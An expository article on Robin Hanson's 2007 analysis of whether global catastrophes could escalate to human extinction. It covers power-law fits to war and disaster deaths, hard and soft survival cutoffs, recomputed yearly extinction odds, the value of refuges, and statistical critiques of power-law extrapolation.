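# Whether catastrophes escalate to human extinction: disaster sizes, social collapse and refuges

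## Why ask whether a catastrophe could become an extinction?

Human extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the few who remain die out. People who study it usually treat it as the extreme case of a wider class of disasters called global catastrophes, most of which would leave somebody alive. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson asked how often a catastrophe would leave no survivors, or too few for the species to survive, and whether people could prepare in a way that changes the outcome for the last survivors. Much of the later debate about shelters for the human species starts from his answer.

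### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

Researchers have not agreed on how bad a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) suggested that 10,000 deaths would be too few and 10 million would be enough, and saw no need for an exact line in between. Ten million is about one in 800 of the people now living, and many past events killed at least that many, including the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza pandemic and both world wars. The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). The higher threshold is more useful for studying extinction, so from here on "global catastrophe" means a disaster that kills a large share of the world's people, whether or not anyone survives.

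Extinction would take much more. People live in a very wide range of environments, and a disaster would have to reach virtually all of them and leave any remaining people unable to feed themselves or reproduce. It would also have to happen faster than people could learn about it and respond. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that the events that could do this have either been very improbable in the past or have no precedent. The broader term "existential risk" covers extinction and also permanent ruin that leaves people alive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Hanson's argument concerns extinction only.

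Catastrophe and extinction are measured in deaths, while social collapse is measured in lost production. Hanson defined it as a fall in productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it. If a flood destroys a tenth of a country's farms and factories and output falls by a tenth, that is a loss, perhaps a terrible one, but not a collapse. If output falls by half, it is a collapse, because most of the loss comes from something other than the flood's direct damage. Hanson compared the danger to a fall on a staircase, where the first missed step matters less than the dozens it may lead to.

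His explanation starts with how societies become productive, which is by accumulating capital. By capital he meant anything that helps people produce more, including soil and ores, buildings and machines, skills, and the arrangements by which people coordinate their work. The value of almost any piece of capital depends on the other capital around it. A nuclear engineer's training, for example, may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. A modern economy also depends on many specialised systems, such as electricity, water, food, transport and sewage, and a long failure of any one of them can make the others fail.

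Hanson thought that a crisis also damages cooperation. Most people keep their promises partly because others will remember if they break them, and that motive weakens when nobody is sure of surviving. A normally honest judge may take a bribe to save his life. Some people then expect to get away with theft, while others stop investing in things that could be stolen. Shortages make some people suddenly rich and the rest resentful. Officials may play down the damage to keep order, but the public expects this and so discounts even honest announcements. Hanson's historical cases include the Roman empire, ancient Sumeria and the Maya, whose cities emptied during a century of reduced rain despite the Maya's long experience of drought.

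Extinction may deserve separate attention from a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone because it also prevents every later generation from existing. In a world of eight billion people, a disaster that kills 99 per cent leaves 80 million alive, and one that kills 99.9 per cent leaves eight million. Hanson observed that somebody who cared only about the number of deaths would not much mind which of the two happened, since the second toll is less than one per cent higher. Going from 99.9 to 100 per cent adds only eight million deaths, but Hanson called it a great harm "above and beyond the number of humans killed" because of the lost generations. He allowed that the loss could be smaller if humanity was about to end anyway, or if some other mammal might within a few million years evolve a society that we would respect, but he thought the harm stood because it is possible that neither is true.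 Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) uses expected value to argue that even a very improbable extinction may be worth preventing, because the value of all future human lives is at stake. How much that adds depends on how much weight one gives to people who may never be born, a question that Bostrom and Cirkovic describe as controversial.

### Disasters with no typical size

No recorded disaster has killed most of humanity, so Hanson had to reason from smaller ones. Whether small disasters are any guide to very large ones depends on how disaster sizes are distributed, and he relied on a power law.

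Many quantities have a typical size. The physicist Mark Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives the example of human height. The tallest adult man on record was 272 centimetres tall and the shortest was 57, a ratio of less than five. Town populations vary far more. At the 2000 census New York had eight million inhabitants and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of more than 150,000. While average height is a rough guide to how tall the next person will be, the average size of a town is almost no help in predicting the size of the largest city.

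For many kinds of disaster, Hanson wrote, severity behaves like the size of towns. The chance of an event whose severity S exceeds some level s, within a short period, is

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

Here k is a constant that sets how common the events are overall, and the tail exponent α sets how quickly they become rarer as severity increases. Severity can be energy released, money lost or land burnt, but from here on it means deaths unless stated otherwise. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula gives a downward-sloping straight line, which is steeper when α is higher.

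Suppose α = 1 and, over some long period, 800 disasters of one kind kill more than 1,000 people each. Doubling the size halves the number, so 400 of them kill more than 2,000, 200 kill more than 4,000, and 100 kill more than 8,000. That leaves 400 disasters with between 1,000 and 2,000 deaths, and their average toll is just under 1,400. Only 200 disasters fall in the next band, from 2,000 to 4,000, but each kills twice as many people on average. Both bands therefore total about 550,000 deaths, as does every higher band. Hanson's own example was the energy of earthquakes, for which he took α to be about one. Over any period, earthquakes with energies between E and 2E then release on average as much energy in total as those between half of E and E.

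At other values of the exponent α, total deaths differ between bands. The table shows total deaths in each band, to the nearest ten thousand, for different values of α. In every case, 800 disasters kill more than 1,000 people.

| Tail exponent α | 1,000 to 2,000 deaths | 2,000 to 4,000 deaths | 4,000 to 8,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 550,000 | 550,000 | 550,000 |
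| 0.5 | 330,000 | 470,000 | 660,000 |

In general, each doubling of size multiplies the harm in a band by 2^(1−α). Disasters that kill about a million people are ten doublings larger than those that kill a thousand. With α = 0.5, the larger band holds 32 times as many deaths as the smaller one, and with α = 2 it holds about a thousandth as many. Hanson suggested that car accidents would have a high exponent, since most involve one or two cars and hardly any involve a hundred. Deaths from supernovae would have a low one, because a supernova that killed anybody on Earth would probably kill a great many.

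When α is below one, each band adds more expected deaths than the one beneath it, and only the number of people alive limits the total. Most of the expected deaths (the long-run average, with each possible toll weighted by its probability) therefore come from events that would kill a large fraction of the world's population, far more than any event in the data used to estimate α. Hanson knew that researchers disputed how far such laws extend, and he used the power law as a reference case for judging whether to worry more or less about a given kind of disaster, depending on whether its largest events prove more or less frequent than the law predicts.

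Hanson's formula gives the chance that an event exceeds a given size, while many authors fit a power law to the density, the relative frequency of events at or very near each size. Newman shows that the density exponent is always exactly one higher than the exponent in Hanson's form. A density exponent of 1.4 and a Hanson exponent of 0.4 therefore describe the same distribution, but a reader who missed the difference would put the first above the critical value of one and the second below it. Throughout what follows, α has Hanson's meaning, and density exponents are reduced by one to match.

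### Where the argument comes from

Hanson's preprint is dated August 2007 and includes thanks to Jason Matheny, among others, for comments. Matheny published his own paper in *Risk Analysis* the same year. Its worked example was the cost-effectiveness of preventing an extinction-level asteroid impact, but it had a short passage on refuges, which Beckstead quotes in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). Matheny wrote that he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity from a range of extinction events. He reported Hanson as arguing that a refuge with as few as 100 permanent residents would significantly improve humanity's chances. Matheny conceded that a hundred people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but he thought this a small setback compared with extinction.

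Matheny's passage introduced the hundred-person refuge to readers who might not have known Hanson's preprint, but it used the number slightly differently. In the preprint, Hanson assumed that one hundred people must be alive and close to one another, after the disaster and the collapse that follows, for humanity to recover. He proposed refuges for "a small group of people" and left open whether a refuge could hold enough of them by itself. Matheny used one hundred as the number of people living in a refuge.

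The paper became a chapter of Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic's edited volume, which Oxford University Press published in July 2008. Two weeks later the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a four-day conference on the same theme. The topics included social collapse, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* page (2008). The organisers launched the book on the first evening, and Hanson lectured the next day. In 2015 Beckstead, a philosopher at the institute, treated Hanson, Matheny and a later paper by Karim Jebari as representative of the case for refuges. His working definition of a refuge was a place designed to be especially likely to survive a global catastrophe and to help with the recovery afterwards.

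### Four claims

Hanson closed his paper by calling it "a very crude and initial analysis", but it makes a connected argument that can be set out as four claims.

1. For some kinds of disaster, most of the expected harm lies in the largest events. This is the power law at work with α below one, and Hanson placed wars, earthquakes, hurricanes and plagues among the disasters to which it applies. Anyone willing to spend money on the small ones, he reasoned, should be willing to spend far more on the very large ones. He made an exception for disasters such as wars and plagues, which often start small and get out of hand, so that stopping the small ones may be the best protection against the large. Elsewhere the two aims can conflict. The usual advice in a small fire in a tall building is to stay put until told to move, and it proved to be bad advice at the World Trade Center.

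2. Social collapse multiplies the deaths. A disruption kills some people directly, and more die afterwards because the systems that fed and protected them no longer work. Hanson supposed that these later deaths add little to the toll of a small disaster and a great deal to the toll of a large one. The numbers he attached to this, and the annual chance of extinction he derived from them, belong to the calculation itself.

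3. If people differ greatly in their power to survive, some disasters will leave a population close to the survival threshold. People might differ because of where they live, what they have stored, how healthy or clever they are, or how well armed. With large differences the death toll approaches the whole population only gradually as disasters grow stronger, which is a soft cutoff. With small differences there is a hard cutoff: a disaster a little stronger than one that leaves many survivors leaves none, and the chance of ending up with about a hundred people is negligible.

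4. Near the threshold, a refuge can tip the outcome. It would have to carry a small group through the disruption, the collapse and the first years of rebuilding, and Hanson thought that it might need isolation, defences or secrecy to keep desperate outsiders from looting it. The aim is to widen the differences between people on purpose, so that a few are far harder to kill than everyone else. Under a hard cutoff he saw almost no use for such preparations, and the best that people could do was to prevent large disasters altogether.

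## How did Hanson estimate the chance of extinction from past disasters?

Hanson took a line that another researcher had fitted to the sizes of past wars and extended it far beyond the largest war on record, to the point where a war would kill everyone. He got the tail exponent α from published studies, but he had no data on what happens when the death toll nears the whole population, because no recorded disaster has come close. He therefore calculated the chance of extinction under two opposite assumptions, and the results differ by a factor of 500.

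### The exponents

Hanson took the exponent for wars from *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003), in which the political scientist Cederman tried to explain a pattern that the physicist and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson had described in 1948. Richardson grouped violent conflicts between 1820 and 1945 by death toll, in powers of ten. His updated tally had 188 conflicts with about a thousand deaths, 63 with about ten thousand, 24 with about a hundred thousand, 5 with about a million, and 2 (the world wars) with about ten million. He found that the number of conflicts fell by a little less than a factor of three with each tenfold increase in deaths.

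Cederman repeated the exercise with 97 wars between states from 1820 to 1997. For each size he worked out what share of the wars had been larger, and he plotted the shares against the sizes with logarithmic scales on both axes. *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles* (2010), a reposted draft of his paper, gives the equation of the line through the points, with logarithms to base ten:

log P(S > s) = 1.27 − 0.41 log s

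The points lie very close to the line (R² = 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and the slope gives an α of 0.41. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore makes wars above it 2.6 times rarer.

For natural hazards, Hanson drew on *Scaling Laws for Natural Disaster Fatalities* (1995), in which Nishenko and Barton of the US Geological Survey (USGS) fitted lines of the same kind to deaths in the United States during the twentieth century. They estimated that a tornado that kills at least ten people strikes the country about every four months, and one that kills at least a thousand about every 167 years, a ratio of about 500. For earthquakes the intervals were nine years and 67 years, a ratio of only seven. A hundredfold increase in size divides the frequency by 100^α, so α is about 1.4 for tornadoes and 0.4 for earthquakes. *Natural Disasters*, a USGS fact sheet that Hanson also cited, shows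 the same split, with earthquakes and hurricanes on one side and floods and tornadoes on the other.

The table lists Hanson's exponents for deaths. The last column, which he did not give, is 2^(1−α), the factor by which expected deaths change with each doubling in size.

| Disaster | α for deaths | Expected deaths in each band, relative to the band half its size |
|---|---|---|
| Measles and whooping cough | 0.26 | 1.67 |
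| Wars | 0.41 | 1.51 |
| Earthquakes | 0.41 | 1.51 |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 1.34 |
| Floods | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Tornadoes | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 0.76 |

Hanson set windstorms aside because the exponent for their energy is 12, which means enormous ones practically never happen. He thought floods, tornadoes and terrorist attacks deserved only some worry.

The American fits cover just one rich country over at most ninety years, and the points follow a straight line over only two to four powers of ten. Nishenko and Barton fitted earthquake deaths in eight countries and got exponents from 0.25 in Italy and Chile to 0.46 in Peru. All are well below one, so there is little doubt about which group earthquakes belong to, although their exact exponent is less certain.

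Hanson's figure for disease is the weakest. *Quasi-Neutral Theory of Epidemic Outbreaks* discusses how long outbreaks last and how large they grow, and it mentions power laws proposed for measles and whooping cough in particular places such as the Faroe Islands. Hanson listed 0.26 as an exponent for deaths. An exponent for outbreak size also works for deaths if the same fraction of patients dies in every outbreak, because multiplying every size by a constant leaves α unchanged. But two childhood diseases in small populations are weak evidence about a pandemic that might kill a large share of humanity.

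### Where the expected deaths lie

At α = 0.41, each doubling in a war's size raises expected deaths by half. A war that kills 6.6 billion people, roughly the world's population when Hanson wrote, is a little over nine doublings larger than one that kills ten million. The band of wars just below 6.6 billion deaths therefore accounts for about 46 times as many expected deaths as the band just below ten million.

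Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, an earlier version of his paper, observed that a power law like this one has no defined mean and in principle no largest event. (This is true whenever α is one or less.) Deaths cannot exceed the population T, so suppose that each event kills either S people or T people, whichever is smaller. Leaving out the tiny contribution of the smallest events, total expected deaths are then

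k × T^(1−α) / (1−α)

and events that kill less than a fraction f of the population make up a share α × f^(1−α) of that total. For wars and f = 0.1, the share is 0.41 × 0.1^0.59, or about a tenth. Roughly nine tenths of the expected deaths from war therefore come from wars that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Wars that kill up to ten million people, the class in which Richardson put the world wars, contribute less than one per cent. The formula also has a consequence that Hanson did not mention, which is that wars strong enough to kill everybody account for a share of 1 − α, or 59 per cent.

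Other researchers have also found that the largest events cause most of the losses in some kinds of past disaster. González-Val (2014), in *War Size Distribution*, found a power-law exponent below one in two collections of war data and across several periods, and concluded that the largest conflicts determine the average loss. Barton and Tebbens (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Life and Economic Losses due to Natural Disasters*, reported that a few large events cause most American deaths from hurricanes and earthquakes, while frequent small ones cause most deaths from floods and tornadoes. Hanson's claim extends to wars hundreds of times deadlier than any in the data, so it holds only if the power law still applies at that scale.

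### Two assumptions about the last survivors

To extend the power law to extinction, Hanson needed a rule for converting a disaster's severity into a death toll when the severity exceeds the number of people alive. He let S be the severity in the power law, T the population just before the disaster, and D the number who die. S can be thought of as the number of people the disaster would kill if the population were unlimited. For ordinary disasters, S and D are the same. They must diverge as S approaches T, but no data show how.

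Under a hard cutoff, the number of deaths is the smaller of the two:

D = min(S, T)

In a world of 6.6 billion people, a disaster of strength 6.5 billion leaves 100 million alive, and one two per cent stronger leaves nobody. The preprint has "max" where it should have "min". This must be a slip, because with "max" every minor earthquake would kill everyone.

Under a soft cutoff, where individual resistance matters, he used a smoother rule:

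1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Solving for D gives S × T / (S + T). Subtracting this from T gives the number of survivors, L:

L = T² / (S + T)

When S is small compared with T, deaths almost equal S and the familiar power law returns. When S equals T, half the population survives. A disaster nine times as strong leaves a tenth alive, and one 99 times as strong leaves one per cent. Far beyond that, each further doubling of strength halves the number of survivors. For fewer than ℓ people to survive, S must exceed approximately T²/ℓ, and putting this into the power law gives

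P(L < ℓ) = k × T^(−2α) × ℓ^α

The chance of ending up with very few survivors therefore follows a power law too, with the same exponent and the sign reversed.

Hanson had little evidence for choosing between the rules. He supported the soft rule by citing experiments on bacteria and spores under extreme shock pressure, in which the surviving fraction fell as a power law. The causes of variation he listed for people are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they would affect survival in a catastrophe that kills most people.

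A few local disasters have come near the limit. Nishenko and Barton found that in Iran and Turkey the number of deadly earthquakes falls along a straight line as death tolls rise, then drops abruptly somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. They suggested that mud-brick and rubble houses there are so lethal that earthquakes often kill nearly as many people as they can. In 1968 an earthquake destroyed every building in the Iranian village of Dasht-e Bayaz and killed 74 per cent of the inhabitants. The survival of a quarter of the villagers is closer to the soft rule than to the hard one, but the rest of the country was still intact.

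The soft rule also explains Hanson's remark that somebody who cared only about the number of deaths should worry most about events that kill roughly half the population. If severities are divided into narrow bands that each span the same ratio of sizes, the expected deaths in a band under his formula are proportional to S^(1−α) / (S + T). That expression is largest when the toll is a fraction 1 − α of the population, which is 59 per cent for wars.

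### Direct deaths and deaths after the collapse

The preprint's only figure uses two lines to plot the frequency of disasters against their severity. The upper line, "Post-Fall Deaths", covers everyone who dies from the disruption or from the social collapse that follows. Hanson matched its right-hand part to the power law for wars. The lower line, "Direct Deaths", covers only the people the disruption itself kills. The lines almost meet for small disasters and move apart as disasters grow.

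Hanson called the lower line speculative. Near extinction, it implies that only one in fifty people who live through the disruption also live through the collapse. He took 100 survivors as the minimum for humanity to survive, so about 5,000 people would need to be alive just after the disruption. The one-in-fifty figure comes from where he drew the line, not from records of any past collapse.

Hanson saw a hint of collapse in the published exponents. For earthquakes the exponent is about 1 for energy and 0.41 for deaths. For hurricanes it is about 1 for energy, 0.98 for financial losses and 0.58 for deaths. If deaths grew in proportion to energy raised to some power β, the exponent for deaths would equal the exponent for energy divided by β. For earthquakes β would have to be about 2.4, so ten times the energy would mean around 275 times the deaths. We would expect deaths to grow this much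 faster than energy if big shocks bring down the systems that keep people alive. Hanson allowed that the pattern need not come from collapse. Cities hold more people than the countryside, and a larger earthquake is more likely to reach one.

Hanson's upper line was supposed to include deaths from famine, disease and social breakdown, but the war data he used for it count only battle deaths. Cederman took his wars from the Correlates of War database, which leaves out civilians, according to an article in Nautilus. Nishenko and Barton's earthquake data do include some of the later deaths Hanson had in mind. They counted indirect deaths, such as those from fires, cold and epidemics, along with direct ones because the reports often made it impossible to tell them apart. If total deaths in war were always three times battle deaths, the line would move to the right by a factor of three and every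 chance of extinction would rise by a factor of 3^0.41, or about 57 per cent. A multiplier that grew with the size of the war would raise the chances further.

### The yearly chances

Under the hard cutoff, Hanson put the chance of a war that kills everyone at roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. Under the soft cutoff, he put the chance at 1 in 500,000 for a war that leaves fewer than a hundred people alive, which he assumed would lead to extinction, and at less than 1 in 3 million for one that leaves nobody.

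Hanson did not print the constant k behind these figures, but it can be calculated from Cederman's line. The 97 wars in 178 years average 0.545 a year. At a severity of 6.6 billion, the equation gives 1.27 − 0.41 × 9.82 = −2.76, so about one war in 570 would be severe enough to kill everyone. At 0.545 wars a year, the yearly chance is about 1 in 1,050, which agrees well with Hanson's hard figure.

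The next table applies the same steps to stronger wars, with T = 6.6 billion. None of its entries come from Hanson.

| Strength of the war | Yearly chance of one at least this strong | Survivors, hard cutoff | Survivors, soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of T | 1 in 410 | 5.9 billion | 6.0 billion |
| T | 1 in 1,050 | none | 3.3 billion |
| 10 × T | 1 in 2,700 | none | 600 million |
| 100 × T | 1 in 6,900 | none | 65 million |
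| 10,000 × T | 1 in 46,000 | none | 660,000 |
| 66 million × T | 1 in 1.7 million | none | 100 |
| 6.6 billion × T | 1 in 11 million | none | 1 |

For the soft cutoff, the recomputed chances are about 1 in 1.7 million for fewer than a hundred survivors and 1 in 11 million for none, each a little over three times lower than Hanson's. His two soft-cutoff figures are consistent with each other, since going from a hundred survivors to one should make the event 100^0.41 = 6.6 times rarer, and 500,000 × 6.6 is 3.3 million. But they are inconsistent with his hard-cutoff figure. Whatever the value of k, the chance under the hard cutoff must be (T/100)^0.41, or about 1,600, times the chance of fewer than a hundred survivors under the soft cutoff. Hanson's 1 in 500,000 therefore implies about 1 in 300 under the hard cutoff, but he gives 1 in 1,000.

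The discrepancy matters less than the gap between the cutoffs. Over a century, the recomputed chance of extinction through war is about 9 per cent under the hard cutoff and about 1 in 17,000 under the soft one. The line fitted to past wars is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how much people vary. Raising T to today's population of eight billion changes little, giving about 1 in 1,130 a year under the hard cutoff and about 1 in 2 million under the soft one.

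Both estimates are also sensitive to the exponent, the soft one much more so. Cederman fitted a second line to the great-power wars of 1495 to 1965 and got a slope of −0.57 for wars with at least 10,000 deaths. If wars above that size stayed as frequent as in the modern data but followed the steeper slope, the hard estimate would fall from 1 in 1,050 to about 1 in 8,900, and the soft one from 1 in 1.7 million to about 1 in 260 million. A small error in the slope causes a very large error in the estimates because they extrapolate so far. Compared with a war that kills ten million people, a war must be about 660 times deadlier to reach the hard cutoff, and about 44 billion times stronger to leave only a hundred people alive under the soft one.

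Hanson applied the same line to earthquakes, with a third of the frequency. Under a hard cutoff, this implies an earthquake that kills everybody on Earth about once in 3,100 years. That is absurd, because local geology limits the maximum size of earthquakes, as Nishenko and Barton noted. Wars have no such obvious physical limit, but they depend on political conditions that change, and Hanson assumed that the future repeats the past. Cederman warned against concluding this from the resemblance between wars and earthquakes, because groups of democracies have made war among themselves virtually unthinkable within a couple of centuries, while continental plates cannot undergo a comparable change.

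### What a lower survival threshold would be worth

Under the soft cutoff, the chance of extinction is proportional to ℓ^α, where ℓ is now the survival threshold. Hanson used this to calculate the benefit of making humanity able to recover from a smaller group. Halving the threshold multiplies the chance by 2^(−0.41), or 0.75, and he correctly gave the benefit as a cut of about 25 per cent in the rate of such events. Halving the strength of each disaster would have the same effect, as would doubling the proportion of people who survive the collapse from one in fifty to one in twenty-five. If nobody died in the collapse, fifty times as many people would be left, and the chance of extinction would fall by a factor of 50^0.41, or about five.

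Hanson also treated doubling the world's population as equivalent to halving the threshold. But in his formula the chance is proportional to T^(−2α), where T is the population, so doubling the population should cut the chance by 43 per cent, as much as quartering the threshold. Doubling the population has the same effect as halving the threshold only if a larger population also suffers proportionally more deaths in the same kind of war.

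There is a bigger discrepancy in Hanson's figure for gene storage. He suggested that a refuge with a robust way to store and implant genes might need fewer people for recovery, perhaps only a single fertile woman. He wrote that lowering the threshold from a thousand people to ten would be the same as making the disaster fifty times rarer. With α = 0.41 the factor is 100^0.41, or 6.6, and a factor of fifty would require an exponent of about 0.85. On these assumptions, gene storage would remove 85 per cent of the risk rather than 98 per cent, which is still valuable but a good deal less than he said.

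The threshold could also be higher. Hanson pointed out that humanity might need many thousands of survivors to recover if they were spread thinly across the world and could not reach one another. A threshold of 10,000 would raise the recomputed chance of extinction from 1 in 1.7 million to about 1 in 250,000 a year, so bringing scattered people together could help as much as protecting more of them.

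Hanson thought that a "more careful and numerically precise analysis" might be well worth the effort. The errors in the preprint support his view, but none of them changes the order of the results. Extinction through war remains hundreds or thousands of times more likely under the hard cutoff than under the soft one.

### From the cutoff to a policy

Hanson recommended refuges only for disasters with a soft cutoff, because only those have a real chance of leaving humanity close to the survival threshold. In the recomputed figures, the chance that a war would leave between 100 and 10,000 people alive is about 1 in 1.7 billion a year under the hard cutoff and about 1 in 300,000 a year under the soft cutoff.

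This is awkward for supporters of refuges, because the soft cutoff, under which refuges can help, also makes extinction very rare. Under that cutoff, a perfect refuge that prevented every extinction through war would remove a risk of about 1 in 1.7 million a year. Under the hard cutoff, reducing the frequency of the largest wars by a tenth would remove a risk of about 1 in 10,500 a year, some 160 times as much. Even somebody who gave the hard cutoff only a 1% chance of being right would expect reducing wars to remove more risk. This comparison leaves out the cost of either measure, and preventing a tenth of the largest wars may be much harder than building a refuge.

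Hanson's reasoning about the hard cutoff also overlooks that a refuge would itself create the differences between people that the hard cutoff assumes do not exist, which strengthens the case for refuges. If a disaster killed everyone outside but left a hundred people alive behind thick walls with years of food, the refuge would have kept humanity at the survival threshold, even if the disaster would otherwise have passed straight from many survivors to none. The refuge would then reduce a risk of 1 in 1,050 a year, and its value could be over a thousand times greater than under the soft cutoff. Hanson's conclusion holds only for disasters against which no shelter would help much. Whether a disaster is of that kind depends on how it kills, which cannot be inferred from the sizes of past wars.

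## Do disaster deaths follow a power law at the largest sizes?

Hanson's estimates depend on extending a straight line hundreds of times past the largest war in the data. In his preprint he mentioned a dispute over whether power laws describe disasters better than lognormal distributions do, citing *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, which had appeared two months earlier. He left the dispute aside as beyond the scope of his chapter. It matters for extinction because the two distributions can give similar probabilities for wars of the sizes on record and still differ by a factor of nearly a hundred in the probability of a war that kills everybody.

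### What a straight line can show

Most researchers who look for a power law, including Cederman, plot the data on two logarithmic scales, look for a straight line and read the exponent from its slope. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on three computer-generated samples of 100 numbers each. The samples came from a power law, an exponential distribution (whose tail thins out quickly) and a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve). All three looked roughly straight on the plot, so a straight line, though necessary for a power law, cannot establish one. A high R² does not establish one either, since a line can account for most of the variance in data from other distributions. Cederman's R² of 0.985 is therefore weak evidence that wars follow a power law.

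The fitted slope can also be misleading. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with α = 1.5 and tried to recover the exponent. Straight lines fitted to histograms gave values from 0.2 to 0.5, and the calculated margins of error did not reveal the mistake. Because these values fall below the critical value of one, anyone who used this method on a hazard whose small events do most of the harm would conclude that the largest events do. Lines fitted to cumulative counts, as Cederman did, gave much closer values of 1.37 to 1.57.

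The alternative that Clauset and colleagues proposed starts by finding the size m above which the data look most like a power law, because few real quantities follow one all the way down. They then estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed sizes most probable. In Hanson's convention the estimate is

α = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

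where x₁ to xₙ are the sizes of the n events above m. Three wars with 20,000, 50,000 and 400,000 deaths, with m at 10,000, have logarithms of 0.69, 1.61 and 3.69. These add up to 5.99, so α is 3/5.99, or 0.50. The standard error is about α/√n, which means that even fifty events fix the exponent only to within about 14 per cent.

This finds the best-fitting power law, which may still describe the data poorly. To test the fit, Clauset and colleagues measure the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted power law. They then generate thousands of artificial data sets from that power law, fit a new power law to each, and count how many have a larger gap than the real data. If a tenth or fewer do, they reject the power law. Finally, they compare the power law with other distributions by calculating which makes the data more probable and whether the difference is larger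 than chance would produce.

The test for rejecting a power law is weak on samples of up to about 100 numbers, which is about the length of lists of wars. When samples of this size were drawn from lognormal and exponential distributions, the average result was a pass, so the test usually failed to reject the power law even though it was wrong.

Clauset and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets for which somebody had claimed a power law. Seventeen passed, but the researchers found the power law truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. For wars from 1816 to 1980 and for terrorist attacks, which also passed, the lognormal did slightly better than the power law, by a margin well within chance. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, the sizes of files downloaded from the web. They remarked that the choice between the two distributions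 may not matter for describing the data, but matters a great deal for extrapolating to rare events such as major earthquakes or meteor impacts.

### Earthquakes and storms

Earthquakes are the clearest example of a power law that fails at the largest sizes. Clauset and colleagues tested 19,302 measurements of ground motion from Californian earthquakes between 1910 and 1992, enough data for the test to work well, and firmly rejected the power law. A power law multiplied by e^(−λs), where s is the size, fit far better. This factor is close to one for sizes well below 1/λ, so the distribution there stays close to a power law, but at larger sizes the frequency falls much faster than any power law allows.

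Beckstead objected to Hanson's use of earthquakes, arguing that rock can withstand only so much pressure before it breaks, which seems to limit earthquakes to a magnitude not much above 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and came nowhere near a global catastrophe, so any power law for earthquakes must stop before extinction becomes a realistic possibility. Beckstead thought that physical limits probably rule out a global catastrophe from hurricanes too.

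Earthquake deaths can follow a power law up to larger sizes than earthquake energy does, because deaths also depend on whom the earthquake hits. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) uses deaths from an international disaster database for 1900 to 2013 and estimates exponents by maximum likelihood. It finds an α of 0.51 ± 0.05 for earthquakes with more than 1,000 deaths and 0.65 ± 0.03 for storms with more than 100 deaths, both close to Hanson's figures of 0.41 and 0.58. It does not test the power law against other distributions. Hanson's power law also has to extend far beyond these data. The 912 earthquakes in the database killed 2.6 million people in total, so a single earthquake that killed 6.6 billion, while shaking only one part of the planet, would have to kill about 2,600 times as many.

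Hanson was probably right that rare large earthquakes deserve the most attention from anyone trying to save lives from earthquakes, because α is below one within the range of the data. Extending the argument to extinction fails for a reason unrelated to statistics.

### Wars

War has no equivalent of the breaking strength of rock, so the evidence has to come from past wars. Clauset analysed the Correlates of War list, which Cederman had also used, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and summarised the results in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The list has 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, ranging from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 in the Second World War. A power law with an α of 0.53 ± 0.07 fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths well. In the test of fit, 78 per cent of the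 artificial data sets lay further from their best fit than the real wars did. Below 7,061 deaths, the points curve away from the line.

That curve helps explain why Clauset's exponent is higher than Cederman's 0.41. Cederman fitted one line to wars of all sizes, and the flatter lower end of the distribution lowers the fitted exponent. The table compares the estimates for deaths in war. Unlike the others, Clauset and colleagues measured severity as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries.

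| Estimate | Events | α |
|---|---|---|
| Cederman | 97 wars between states, 1820–1997 | 0.41 |
| Clauset | 51 wars between states, 1823–2003 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
| Clauset and colleagues | 70 wars, 1816–1980, relative to population | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | wars of all kinds, 1816–2007, over 3,000 deaths | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | armed conflicts, 1946–2008, over 1,000 deaths | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
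| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | battle deaths, 1989–2014, over 1,000 deaths | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

Every estimate is below one, although the sources count different things, so Hanson's view that the largest wars cause most of the deaths is well supported for wars of the sizes seen so far. But his exponent is the lowest in the table, and a lower exponent makes extinction more likely. For terrorism, Clauset and colleagues estimated 1.4 ± 0.2 from attacks with at least 12 deaths, which agrees with the figure that led Hanson to treat terrorist attacks as a lesser worry.

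Clauset also tested whether the future of war can be expected to resemble the past, as Hanson had to assume. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of the list. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, and ten of those began after 1913. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, about one every 13 years. Many scholars see this "long peace" as a sign that war has changed. Clauset checked whether chance could explain it by repeatedly simulating history, keeping the dates of all 95 wars and giving each a size drawn at random from the list. In 62 per cent of the simulations, there was a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11 per cent had a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939. He calculated that the present pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it could be statistically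 distinguished from chance.

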